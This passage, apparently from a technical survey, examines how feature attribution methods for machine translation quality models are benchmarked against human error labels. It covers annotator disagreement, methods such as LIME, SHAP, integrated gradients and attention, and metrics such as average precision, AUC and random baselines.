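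Some of the disagreement is about where an error begins and ends. Lommel and colleagues give the example of a Spanish translation that used "había sido" ("had been") instead of "había ido" ("had gone"). One translator marked only "sido", and another marked both words, though they had found the same error and would have corrected it the same way. Word order errors are especially difficult to mark because there are often several ways to repair them, and the repair determines which words count as wrong. In the sentence about the Serbian troops, an annotator has a reason to highlight "20" and "August" only if they would move the date to the front.

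Translators also differ in how many problems they mark. In the same 150 Spanish–English sentences, one translator marked 98 and another marked 255.

### What changes with a different annotator

*Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how much the choice of annotator affects a comparison of methods. Most of the methods it compared use signals from inside the translation system, such as the surprisal of each word (the negative logarithm of the probability the system gave it), and the study was not explaining the scores of a quality model. But like feature attribution methods, these methods assign a number to each piece of the translation, and the study checked them against human labels, so the same difficulty arises.

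Sarti and colleagues compared ten methods for detecting translation errors with XCOMET, a model trained on human error spans, across twelve translation directions. For English–Italian and English–Dutch, they had six complete sets of corrections to the same machine translations, each by a different professional translator. The texts were social media posts and biomedical abstracts. They used only translators who had worked without error highlights, because highlights influence what people edit. They turned the edits into six sets of error labels per language.

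The error labels for a sentence depend on which translator corrected it. In an English question about why people "jump through extra hoops" to install Google Maps, the machine translated the idiom literally into Italian as making an extra jump. One translator changed the jump to a step. Another used an Italian idiom about somersaults. A third rewrote most of the sentence and changed "people" to "iPhone users", which is not in the English. Every word that this third translator replaced was labeled an error.

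Across the whole English–Italian set, individual translators changed between 6 and 22 percent of the tokens. For Dutch, the range was 7 to 34 percent.

The choice of translator can also reverse the order of two methods. One is the larger XCOMET model in its default form, which simply marks tokens as errors or not. The other runs the translation system ten times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much each token's surprisal varies. The table gives their F1 scores for English–Italian, with the translators arranged by how much they edited:

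| Share of tokens the translator changed | XCOMET, default | Variance of surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 8% | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 11% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 15% | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 18% | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 22% | 0.32 | 0.40 |

XCOMET does better when the error labels come from the three translators who edited least, and worse when they come from the three who edited most. The methods tie at 0.30 when scores are averaged over all six translators. In Dutch, XCOMET is ahead only on the labels from the translator who edited least.

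Part of the reversal comes from how the scores are computed. XCOMET's default marks are fixed, while Sarti and colleagues chose, for each set of labels, the cut-off for the variance method that gave the best F1. The variance method could therefore mark more tokens when a translator had edited more. Attribution methods all produce continuous scores, so none would have this advantage over another.

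The choice of translator also affects comparisons between continuous scores. One method measures how widely the translation system spreads its attention weights. With labels from the Italian translator who edited least, its average precision (AP) was 0.12, twice the chance level and equal to that of the variance method. With another translator's labels, its AP was 0.11, exactly the chance level, while the variance method's was 0.19.

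The larger differences are more stable. When Sarti and colleagues used XCOMET's probabilities instead of its fixed marks, XCOMET had a higher AP than every method based on the translation system, for all six Italian and all six Dutch translators. They conclude that rankings are generally consistent, but that with a single set of labels the uncertainty ranges of the best methods largely overlap. They recommend collecting several sets. Using several sets, they also counted how many translators changed each token and correlated the methods' scores with these counts. The correlations rose as they added translators.

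Professional translators' edits match each other poorly. An Italian translator's edits had an average F1 of 0.39 when compared with those of the other five, so a method with an F1 well below 1 may be about as good as a person.

MLQE-PE has one correction per sentence. If many translators shared the work, their habits may partly cancel out over a test set, unlike those of the Italian translators, who each corrected every sentence. Still, a difference of a few hundredths between two attribution methods on such labels could easily depend on who made the corrections. The Eval4NLP labels depend less on any one person because they combine the judgements of at least three people for most sentences, although the majority vote hides how much they disagreed.

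## How attribution methods score each word

The test compares the error labels with the word scores from an attribution method. These scores depend on the method's formula and on several choices the experimenter makes when applying it. Some methods only require running the quality model on altered sentences, while others require its gradients, hidden states or attention weights.

### Removing words

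Leave-one-out is the simplest method. The experimenter runs the quality model on a sentence pair $x$, runs it again without token $i$, and takes the difference:

$$a_i = M(x) - M(x_{\setminus i}).$$

Deleting each token in turn takes one run per token plus one for the full pair. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used a version of this method on classifiers of film reviews. Some words had negative importance, meaning the classifier did better without them. One was "bonehead" in a review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". For quality models, Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues (2021), in *IST-Unbabel 2021 Submission for the Explainable Quality Estimation Shared Task*, did not delete the token but replaced it with the placeholder used for hidden words in XLM-R's original training.

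Leave-one-out can miss errors when a translation has more than one. Suppose a model gives a score of −1 to any translation with errors and 0 to any without. If a translation has two errors, deleting either one leaves the score at −1, so both get an attribution of zero.

LIME removes several words at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, draw random subsets of the words, run the model on each shortened text, and fit a linear function to the outputs. Let $z_i$ be 1 if a subset $z$ includes word $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. LIME looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

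$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(M(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2},$$

where $D$ is the distance between the full text and the shortened one, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the influence of distant subsets fades. The weight $w_i$ is the attribution of word $i$. Like leave-one-out, LIME needs only the model's outputs, but it may need thousands of them.

Two features of the original design work better for readers than for a benchmark. Ribeiro and colleagues limit how many words can have a non-zero weight, which keeps explanations short but leaves the other words tied at zero. They also treat a text as a bag of words, so two occurrences of "in" would share a weight even if only one was an error. More fundamentally, no set of weights describes the model well if the model is far from linear around the sentence. The experimenter can check this by measuring how well the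 linear function fits the sampled outputs.

SHAP averages a word's contribution over every order in which one could add the words to an empty input. With $n$ words,

$$a_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[M(S \cup \{i\}) - M(S)\big],$$

where the sum runs over all subsets $S$ of the other words. In the example with two errors, whichever error comes first lowers the score by 1 and the other changes nothing, so each gets −0.5.

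Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define $M(S)$ as the model's expected output when only the words in $S$ are known. Experimenters have to approximate this, for example by filling the other positions with a fixed stand-in. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of word contributions, only this formula has three properties:

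- The attributions and a constant add up exactly to the model's output.
- A missing word gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every subset, its attribution does not fall.

The exact calculation needs an output for every subset. A source and translation with 25 tokens between them have about 34 million subsets. Kernel SHAP reduces the cost by sampling subsets and fitting a linear function, as LIME does, but with weights that lead to the SHAP values. A subset of $k$ words gets the weight

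$$\pi(k) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}.$$

For a ten-word sentence, this weight is 0.1 for a subset of one or nine words and about 0.0014 for a subset of five. The most informative subsets are therefore nearly empty or nearly complete, whereas LIME gives high weight only to nearly complete ones.

A small function shows how the three methods differ. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point $(2, 3)$, with 0 standing for a missing input. We can think of $x_1$ as a source word and $x_2$ as its translation, since the effect of each depends on the other. Removing either input lowers the output from 6 to 0, so leave-one-out gives 6 and 6, which add up to twice the output. SHAP averages each input's contribution over both orders of adding them. The input added first contributes 0 and the one added second contributes 6, so SHAP gives 3 and 3. LIME with equal weights on all four subsets also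 gives 3 and 3, but its linear function has a constant of −1.5, so it predicts 4.5 for the full input instead of 6.

### Gradients

Gradient methods need access to the network's weights, but they avoid deleting words. Each token enters the network as a vector $e_i$, its embedding, and the gradient $\partial M/\partial e_i$ contains the slope of the output with respect to each number in that vector. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the corresponding number and adds up the products:

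$$a_i = \sum_k e_{ik}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial e_{ik}}.$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores for all tokens. For $f = x_1x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, the slopes are 3 and 2. Multiplying them by the inputs gives $2 \times 3 = 6$ and $3 \times 2 = 6$, the same scores as leave-one-out.

The slope can be close to zero even where an input matters, as on the flattening curve in Sarpong and Commey's example. To avoid this, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

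$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

Here $x_i$ is a single number in the input, and a token's score is the sum over the numbers in its vector. In practice, the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. For $f = x_1x_2$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the line consists of the points $(2t, 3t)$, where the slopes are $3t$ and $2t$. The attributions are

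$$a_1 = 2\int_0^1 3t\,dt = 3, \qquad a_2 = 3\int_0^1 2t\,dt = 3.$$

The integrated gradients scores sum to 6, the difference between the output and its value at the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for any differentiable model, which is why integrated gradients gives an input a nonzero score even where the curve has flattened.

Methods that satisfy completeness can still assign different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with the Shapley approach on $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$. The table also covers the other methods and the product example, with a baseline of zero throughout.

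| Method | $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3) | $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 6, 6 | 1, 1 |
| LIME, all subsets weighted equally | 3, 3 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| SHAP | 3, 3 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Slope alone | 3, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Gradient times input | 6, 6 | 1, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |

For the minimum, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller input, because only $x_1$ affects the output along the line. SHAP splits the credit because removing either input would make the output zero. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

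Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy a set of reasonable axioms, although Sarpong and Commey point out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they couldn't think of an experiment that would show whether a problem came from the attribution method or the model. This is also the main difficulty with the translation test.

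The baseline can change the ranking of the inputs. If the baseline for the product is $(1, 1)$ instead of $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients gives 2 and 3, so $x_2$ ranks above $x_1$ instead of tying with it. Text has no obvious baseline. Fomicheva and colleagues used zero vectors for simplicity and expected a better-informed baseline to improve their results.

For a quality model, the baseline also determines what the attributions explain. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, which for an image classifier means no evidence of the object. With standardised DA scores, however, an output of zero means a translation of average quality. If the model gives a baseline of zero vectors a very low score, the attributions explain why the translation scores higher than the baseline, but the experimenter wants to know why it scores lower than a good translation.

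Experimenters also implement integrated gradients differently. Treviso and colleagues divide the gradients by their length before adding up the dimensions, so their scores no longer sum to the change in output.

### Noise

The information bottleneck replaces part of a hidden layer with noise and measures how much of the original the model needs. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, developed this version for image classifiers. If $R$ is one number in a hidden layer, they replace it with

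$$Z = \lambda R + (1 - \lambda)\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with the same mean and variance as $R$ has across the data. At $\lambda = 1$ the original passes through intact, and at $\lambda = 0$ only noise remains. For each input, an optimiser then looks for the values of $\lambda$ that minimise

$$\text{task loss} + \beta \times \text{information kept}.$$

The first term penalises damage to the prediction, and the second penalises the information that gets through. Schulz and colleagues start with $\lambda$ at about 0.993 everywhere and take ten optimisation steps, with ten noisy copies of the input at each step, so one explanation takes 100 runs of the model. The method requires gradients and the ability to alter a hidden layer.

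If $r$ is the number of standard deviations by which $R$ differs from its mean, the information kept is

$$-\ln(1-\lambda) + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2r^2 - 1}{2},$$

which is zero when $\lambda = 0$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, it is about 0.44, or 0.64 bits after dividing by $\ln 2$. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) adapts the method to text by adding up the information in all the numbers of a token's hidden state.

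An attribution score of zero guarantees that the model can make its prediction without the information at that position. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the model might still use that information when there is no noise. This matters when a translation has several errors. If one error is enough to keep the predicted score low, the optimiser can let less information through by covering the others with noise. Those errors will then get low attribution scores even though they contributed to the original prediction.

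De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, demonstrate the problem using a network that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. An exhaustive search for the smallest sufficient input keeps a single 8, although the network is right almost every time and so must have counted all the 8s and 1s. The information bottleneck also gives low scores to some digits that the network had to count. De Cao and colleagues propose training a small second network to predict, from the first network's hidden states alone, which inputs the first network can do without. The second network masks a digit only if those states already show that the digit is irrelevant.

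### Attention

Attention weights are available from an ordinary run of the model, without gradients or altered inputs. With $H$ heads and $n$ tokens, the usual score for token $j$ in one layer is the average weight that all positions place on it:

$$a_j = \frac{1}{Hn}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha^{(h)}_{ij}.$$

Averaging across heads can hide one that concentrates on errors, so Treviso and colleagues also scored each head separately. The larger XLM-R has 24 layers with 16 heads each, which gives 384 possible explanations of the same prediction. Using error labels to choose among them can bias the comparison. In another variant, Treviso and colleagues used only the weights that connect the source with the translation, after noticing that some heads plausibly linked words across the two sentences.

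A large attention weight has little effect if the vector it multiplies is short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure the length of the whole product. In one head, position $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$ to position $i$, where

$$f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O$$

applies the head's value transformation and then its output matrix. The score is $\alpha_{ij}\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$. Suppose two words have attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their vectors have lengths of 0.5 and 2. The scores become $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ and $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$, which reverses the order.

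Kobayashi and colleagues found this effect in BERT, an English-language transformer similar to XLM-R. Separators between texts, full stops and commas receive very large attention weights, but their vectors are so short that they contribute little. For most other tokens, the weight and the vector's length are almost unrelated. The length typically varies by only about 22 percent around its average, so a fourfold difference like the one in the example would be unusual.

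Scaling by length may also favour rare words. In BERT, a word's frequency rank correlated at 0.75 with the length of its vector but at only 0.06 with its attention weight. Rare words are probably harder to translate, so scaled attention could match error labels better partly because it favours them. The lengths affect the model's computation, but they don't show whether the model treated a word as an error.

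Treviso and colleagues use the length of the value vector alone, before multiplying it by the output matrix. Because that matrix can stretch some vectors more than others, their scores may rank words differently from Kobayashi and colleagues' original formula. Both versions ignore direction, so two long vectors get high scores even if they cancel in the sum.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical objection to interpreting attention weights. If an input has more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions, infinitely many sets of weights can produce the same output. BERT's value vectors have 64 dimensions, and many sentence pairs have fewer than 64 tokens, so the objection applies mainly to long sentences.

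Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, object for a different reason. People who use attention as an explanation usually want to know which input tokens were most relevant to the prediction, and Bastings and Filippova argue that gradient-based and similar methods are better suited to that question. Attention weights describe one step of the computation, while the other methods measure a token's effect on the output. Still, attention matches error labels well enough to be a serious competitor to these methods.

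Value zeroing combines attention with perturbation. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, include it in a comparison on translation systems. It sets one token's value vector to zero, leaves all the attention weights unchanged, and measures how far the hidden state at another position turns:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}, \tilde{x}_i\big),$$

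where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the original hidden state and $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ is the one without token $j$'s value vector. The sentence stays complete, but the result is an effect on a hidden state, which may or may not affect the final score.

### Rationalizers

A rationalizer builds word selection into the model instead of explaining an existing model. Treviso and colleagues train two parts of a network together. One computes a probability of keeping each token, and the other predicts the quality score from the tokens that remain. During training, the network uses these probabilities to sample a mask of values between 0 and 1, from a distribution smooth enough for gradients to pass through. At test time, the probabilities are the word scores.

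A rationalizer has the advantage that its prediction depends on the words it selects. But Fomicheva and colleagues note that constraining a model this way often makes it less accurate, and that the selected words need not explain the predictions of an unconstrained model. They therefore tested only methods that work on an already trained model.

### Embeddings or hidden states

The same attribution method can give a word different scores depending on its settings. The benchmark could include 72 versions of integrated gradients alone, because there are twelve possible layers, three ways of merging word pieces, and a choice between signed and absolute values.

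The first step is to choose a layer. Gradient methods can treat the hidden states of any layer as the input and attribute the output to them, and the information bottleneck can add noise at any layer.

The embeddings can be used for attribution even though they contain no context, which is why Fomicheva and colleagues avoided them. An attribution to the embeddings still uses the whole network, which compares the translation with the source. If replacing "pub" with a better word would raise the score, a method can detect that at the embedding of "pub". But the effect comes from a combination of words, and the method has to divide it among them, which is difficult.

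The product example shows how attributing to a later layer can help. Suppose an early layer multiplies the source word $x_1$ by its translation $x_2$ and stores the product in the hidden state at the translation's position, and the output depends only on that state. Integrated gradients gives 3 to each word when applied to the inputs, but all 6 to the translation when applied to the hidden states. The hidden-state scores therefore match error labels on the translation better, although both attributions are correct. If the network stored the product at the source word's position, the hidden-state scores would match those labels worse than the input scores, because the translation would get 0.

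Fomicheva and colleagues found that layers 9 to 11 of 12 best matched the error labels for all three language pairs and across attribution methods. They chose the layer using separate development data and reported results for layer 10. The number of layers a model needs to combine the relevant words probably varies with the task. In De Cao and colleagues' question-answering experiments, a 24-layer network needed 13 to 16 layers before its hidden states showed that a hotel's name was irrelevant to a question about a football team's practice ground.

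The last layer can be useless for scoring words. In the TransQuest design, the output depends only on the final vector at the front marker, so a gradient method applied to the words' final hidden states gives every word zero. Treviso and colleagues' models instead average the hidden states at all the word positions, so even the last ones can affect the output.

### What a hidden state contains

A high attribution to the hidden state at "withdrawal" means that the model used information stored at that position, which may have come from other words. Brunner and colleagues estimated how much of each hidden state in BERT comes from the token at its own position, using the size of the hidden state's gradient with respect to each input token. The median share was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the twelfth.

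These shares are less alarming given that the sequences had 58 tokens on average, so an equal division would give each token under 2 percent. In the last two layers, the token at the same position was still the largest contributor in about 70 percent of cases. Brunner and colleagues could also identify 93 percent of the original tokens from their last hidden states with a simple linear transformation.

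A hidden state can identify the word at its position even if the model's score depends on a different word. The hidden state at "withdrawal" may make it easy to recover "withdrawal" while the part that lowers the quality score comes from "Austria". Brunner and colleagues found that most of the information a hidden state takes from other tokens comes from nearby ones, so misplaced attributions may often fall close to the real error. A method could still lose credit for these near misses, since the test compares individual words. Their estimates come from BERT and themselves rely on a gradient method, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a quality model built on XLM-R.

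### Merging word pieces

When XLM-R splits a word into pieces, Fomicheva and colleagues give the word the highest score among them. Treviso and colleagues tried the sum, the mean and the maximum, and chose the sum because it performed best overall.

Suppose "withdrawal" is split into three pieces with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, while "Austria" is a single piece with a score of 0.5. Summing the scores ranks "withdrawal" first, with 0.7. Taking the maximum or the mean ranks "Austria" first, because "withdrawal" then scores only 0.3 or about 0.23. Summing preserves completeness, but it tends to give higher scores to words with many pieces when most scores are positive. Such words are often rare, so the sum, like scaled attention, may find errors partly by giving rare words high scores.

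### Reversing the sign

For the benchmark, a high score has to mean that a word is harmful, but the raw scores of many methods have the opposite sign:

| Method | What it needs from the model | Raw score of a word that lowers the quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, LIME, SHAP | Outputs for altered sentences | Normally negative |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Gradients | Normally negative |
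| Length of the gradient vector | Gradients | Zero or positive |
| Information bottleneck | Gradients and a hidden layer to alter | Zero or positive |
| Attention weights | Attention weights | Positive |
| Scaled attention | Attention weights and value vectors | Zero or positive |
| Rationalizer | A new model with built-in selection | Between 0 and 1 |

For methods that produce negative scores, the experimenter multiplies all the scores by −1 if the model predicts DA. The scores keep their sign if the model was trained on HTER, because errors raise its output. The experimenter also reverses the sign of the glass-box method's log-probabilities.

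Some experimenters discard the sign instead. Nourbakhsh and colleagues reduce each token's gradient vector to its length, which is never negative. This worked better than averaging for their purpose of helping a second translation system learn from the attributions. When the goal is to find errors, however, discarding the sign can rank a word that raises the quality score above one that lowers it. If "Serbian" raises the score by 0.7 and "Austria" lowers it by 0.5, reversed scores put "Austria" first, while absolute values put "Serbian" first.

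Attention and the information bottleneck give unsigned scores, which show that a word mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the translation's score. This may matter little in a bad translation, because the important words are often the mistranslated ones. In a good translation, words that support a high score can rank above the few errors. Treviso and colleagues found that their best explanations matched the labels less well on better translations. They put this down to the small number of errors and suggested making the explanation focus on words linked to low scores.

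The order of the steps matters when the scores for a word's pieces have different signs. If a word's two pieces have raw scores of −0.6 and 0.1, taking the maximum and then reversing the sign gives −0.1, which makes the word look slightly helpful. Reversing the signs first and then taking the maximum gives 0.6.

### Using or ignoring the source

Every method in the table also scores the source words, but Fomicheva and colleagues ignore those scores, which can remove much of the explanation. In the product example, integrated gradients on the inputs assigns half of the output to the source word, and the benchmark would leave out that half. More is lost if the model gave a low score mainly because the source contains a rare name or a difficult idiom. Nearly all of a faithful attribution would then fall on the source, and the ranking of the translated words would depend on small differences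 among their scores.

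## How explanations are scored against the labels

An attribution method gives each word a number, while the error labels are yes or no. Standard measures exist for scoring systems that predict word labels directly. Zerva and colleagues ranked such systems at WMT 2022 by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) and also reported F1. These measures are calculated from four counts: errors the system marked (TP), correct words it marked (FP), errors it missed (FN) and correct words it left unmarked (TN).

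$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Getting these counts from an attribution requires a cut-off above which a word counts as marked. In the sentence "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal", a majority of annotators highlighted "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal". Suppose a method gives "withdrawal" 0.9, "Austria" 0.7, "on" 0.4, "in" 0.3, and everything else 0.1. F1 is 0.80 with a cut-off of 0.5, 0.67 with a cut-off of 0.35, and 0.86 with a cut-off of 0.2, although the attribution is the same each time. Finding a good cut-off usually requires word labels, which participants in the WMT explanation task were not allowed to use, so Zerva and colleagues asked them for continuous scores only.

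A single cut-off for all sentences would also be unfair, because attributions from different sentences are not on the same scale. Integrated gradients scores tend to be larger when the model's output is far from its output for the baseline, and the average attention weight is smaller in a long sentence. Fomicheva and colleagues therefore compute each metric within one sentence and average over the test set. Only the ranking of words by score within each sentence matters, so the task description for the Eval4NLP competition, *Explainable Quality Estimation* (2021), did not require normalised scores.

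The average gives every sentence the same weight, so the only error word in one sentence counts as much as ten error words together in another.

### The four metrics

Suppose a sentence has $n$ tokens, of which $K$ are errors, and let $w_j$ be 1 if token $j$ is an error and 0 otherwise. Let $e_i$ be the token with the $i$-th highest attribution, and let $r_1 < \ldots < r_K$ be the ranks of the errors in this ordering.

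Recall at top-K is the share of the errors that are among the $K$ highest-scored tokens:

$$\text{Recall at top-}K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_{e_i}.$$

Accuracy at top-1 is $w_{e_1}$, which is 1 if the highest-scored token is an error. Its average over a test set is the share of sentences in which the method scores an error highest.

Average precision (AP) goes down the ranking and stops at each error. The precision there is the share of errors among the tokens so far, and AP is the mean of these precisions:

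$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{i}{r_i}.$$

AUC compares every error with every correct token and counts how often the error has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{K(n-K)}\sum_{j:\,w_j=1}\;\sum_{l:\,w_l=0}\Big(\mathbf{1}[a_j > a_l] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a_j = a_l]\Big).$$

With the full stop, the sentence about the Serbian troops has 11 tokens, 3 of them errors. The invented scores above rank "withdrawal" first, "Austria" second, "on" third and "in" fourth. Two of the three errors are in the top three, so recall at top-3 is 2/3. The first token is an error, so accuracy at top-1 is 1. The errors have ranks 1, 2 and 4, which gives

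$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{2} + \frac{3}{4}\right) \approx 0.917.$$

There are $3 \times 8 = 24$ pairs of one error token and one correct token. Only one pair is in the wrong order, with "on" above "in", so AUC is $23/24 \approx 0.958$.

The table adds two other rankings of the same sentence:

| Ranking | Recall at top-3 | Accuracy at top-1 | AP | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
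| withdrawal, Austria, on, in, then the rest | 0.667 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.958 |
| on, withdrawal, Austria, in, then the rest | 0.667 | 0 | 0.639 | 0.875 |
| withdrawal, Austria, then the rest, with "in" last | 0.667 | 1 | 0.758 | 0.667 |

Recall at top-3 is the same for all three rankings because it doesn't depend on the order within the top three or on anything ranked lower. The third ranking has a higher AP than the second but a lower AUC.

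This reversal occurs because AUC and AP penalise the same mistake differently. The first ranking has one mistake, which places the correct token "on" above "in". AUC counts "on" as one of the eight correct tokens in the sentence, or 1/8. AP counts it as one of the four tokens ranked at or above "in", or 1/4. Averaged over the three errors, the mistake lowers AUC by 1/24 and AP by 1/12. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove the general result in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. Correcting the order of two neighbouring items raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the area under the precision–recall curve, which AP summarises, by more near the top.

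Fomicheva and colleagues report AP because AUC can look too optimistic when one label is much rarer than the other. McDermott and colleagues reject rarity as a general reason to prefer AP and argue that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter. When nobody has a particular use in mind, they see no reason to value one correction above another, which favours AUC. However, if the argument for the translation test is right, errors should get the *highest* attributions, which is a reason to give the top of the ranking more weight here. The top also matters more to a translator who will look at only two or three highlighted words.

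Recall at top-K marks the $K$ highest-scoring tokens in a sentence with $K$ errors. Each missed error therefore comes with exactly one false alarm, so recall, precision and F1 are equal. Because the cut-off comes from the labels, the metric measures how well a method ranks the tokens, but not whether it can determine how many are wrong.

Ties also complicate scoring. In a sample output on the Eval4NLP page, the English translation of an Estonian sentence about bronze tools has four errors: "Bronking", "long", "term" and "handholds". "Long" has a score of 0.6, as do three correct words, so its rank could be anything from 5 to 8. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.94. The AP formula has no rule for ties, so AP could be anything from 0.81 to 0.89, depending on how one breaks them. The Eval4NLP organisers define AP by score thresholds, which admit all four tied words at once and give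 0.81. How ties are handled matters most for a method like LIME, which may leave many words tied at zero.

### What random scores achieve

If the scores are random, each error has a $K/n$ chance of being in the top $K$, so the expected recall at top-K is $K/n$, the sentence's error rate. The expected accuracy at top-1 is the same. For the sentence about the Serbian troops, both are $3/11 \approx 0.27$, compared with 0.30 for its ten words without the full stop. The expected AUC is 0.50 whatever the error rate.

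Researchers often assume that the expected AP also equals the error rate. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, shows that it is higher, and that the gap is large for short lists. With two relevant items among five, averaging over all ten possible orders gives 0.593, not 0.40. An item that happens to come first contributes a precision of 1, however rare such items are. Bestgen's procedure adds up the probability of each relevant item at each rank, which is equivalent to

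$$E[\text{AP}] = \frac{1}{n}\left[H_n + \frac{K-1}{n-1}\,(n - H_n)\right], \qquad H_n = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{n}.$$

For 11 tokens and 3 errors, this is 0.42. The gap is below 0.01 only for lists of about 600 items or more, far longer than a typical sentence. *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (2025) also derives the variance of AP when only the top $k$ items count, which can be used to calculate how far a random ranking's score is likely to be from the expected score.

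The results of Fomicheva and colleagues fit these calculations. Random scores had a recall of 0.33 for Romanian–English, 0.37 for Estonian–English and 0.65 for Nepali–English, close to the error rates of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.66. The AP of random scores was higher, at 0.43, 0.47 and 0.70. Recall differs slightly from the error rate partly because recall is averaged over sentences, while the error rate is a share of all words.

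Raw scores can therefore be very misleading across languages. Integrated gradients had a recall of 0.72 for Nepali–English and 0.62 for Romanian–English, which makes it look better at finding Nepali errors. But random scores alone reached 0.65 for Nepali. One way to correct for this is to calculate how much of the distance between a random score and a perfect one the method covers:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{random}}{1 - \text{random}}.$$

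Cohen's kappa corrects annotator agreement for chance in the same way. Neither Fomicheva and colleagues nor Zerva and colleagues report corrected scores, so the last column below is a new calculation from their published averages.

| Language pair and system | Recall at top-K | Random | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepali–English, integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Romanian–English, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
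| Pashto–English, best system at WMT 2022 | 0.715 | 0.614 | 0.26 |
| English–Czech, best system at WMT 2022 | 0.561 | 0.363 | 0.31 |
| Chinese–English, best system at WMT 2022 | 0.379 | 0.093 | 0.32 |

Correcting the WMT scores for chance changes how the language pairs rank. Pashto–English has the highest raw recall of the nine pairs, but its best system achieves only about a quarter of the possible improvement over random. Chinese–English has about half the raw recall but scores higher after the correction.

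These corrected figures are rough because WMT's random baseline is a single draw of random numbers. Its AUC should be 0.50, but it was 0.463 for Chinese–English and 0.527 for English–Russian. Averaging $K/n$ over the sentences would give the expected recall without this noise. The correction also can't make the Chinese–English labels, which come from MQM spans, comparable to the Pashto and Czech labels, which come from post-editing.

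Correcting each sentence's score before averaging can change the order of methods on a test set, whereas correcting the averages cannot, because all the methods share one random score. Suppose a method has a recall of 1 on a sentence with an error rate of 0.1, and 0.5 on one with an error rate of 0.5. The corrected scores are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.50, while correcting the averages (0.75 and 0.30) gives 0.64. Feng and Karmaker (2023), in *Joint upper & expected value normalization for evaluation of retrieval systems*, corrected scores in a similar way for each query in two collections of web searches. This changed the ranking of some of the eight methods they compared. Some significant differences disappeared and others became significant, especially for queries where a random order already scored well. Nobody seems to have tried this on translation errors, although Zerva and colleagues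 released the labels and all the submissions, which are enough to do it.

### Which sentences count

Fomicheva and colleagues drop sentences whose tokens all have the same label, such as the one about the Serbian troops with its post-editing labels, because the metrics don't work for them. AUC is undefined because there are no pairs to compare. If there are no errors, recall and AP would require dividing by zero, and if every token is an error, both are 1 for any ranking. Dropping these sentences tends to remove the worst translations, and which sentences are dropped depends on the source of the labels.

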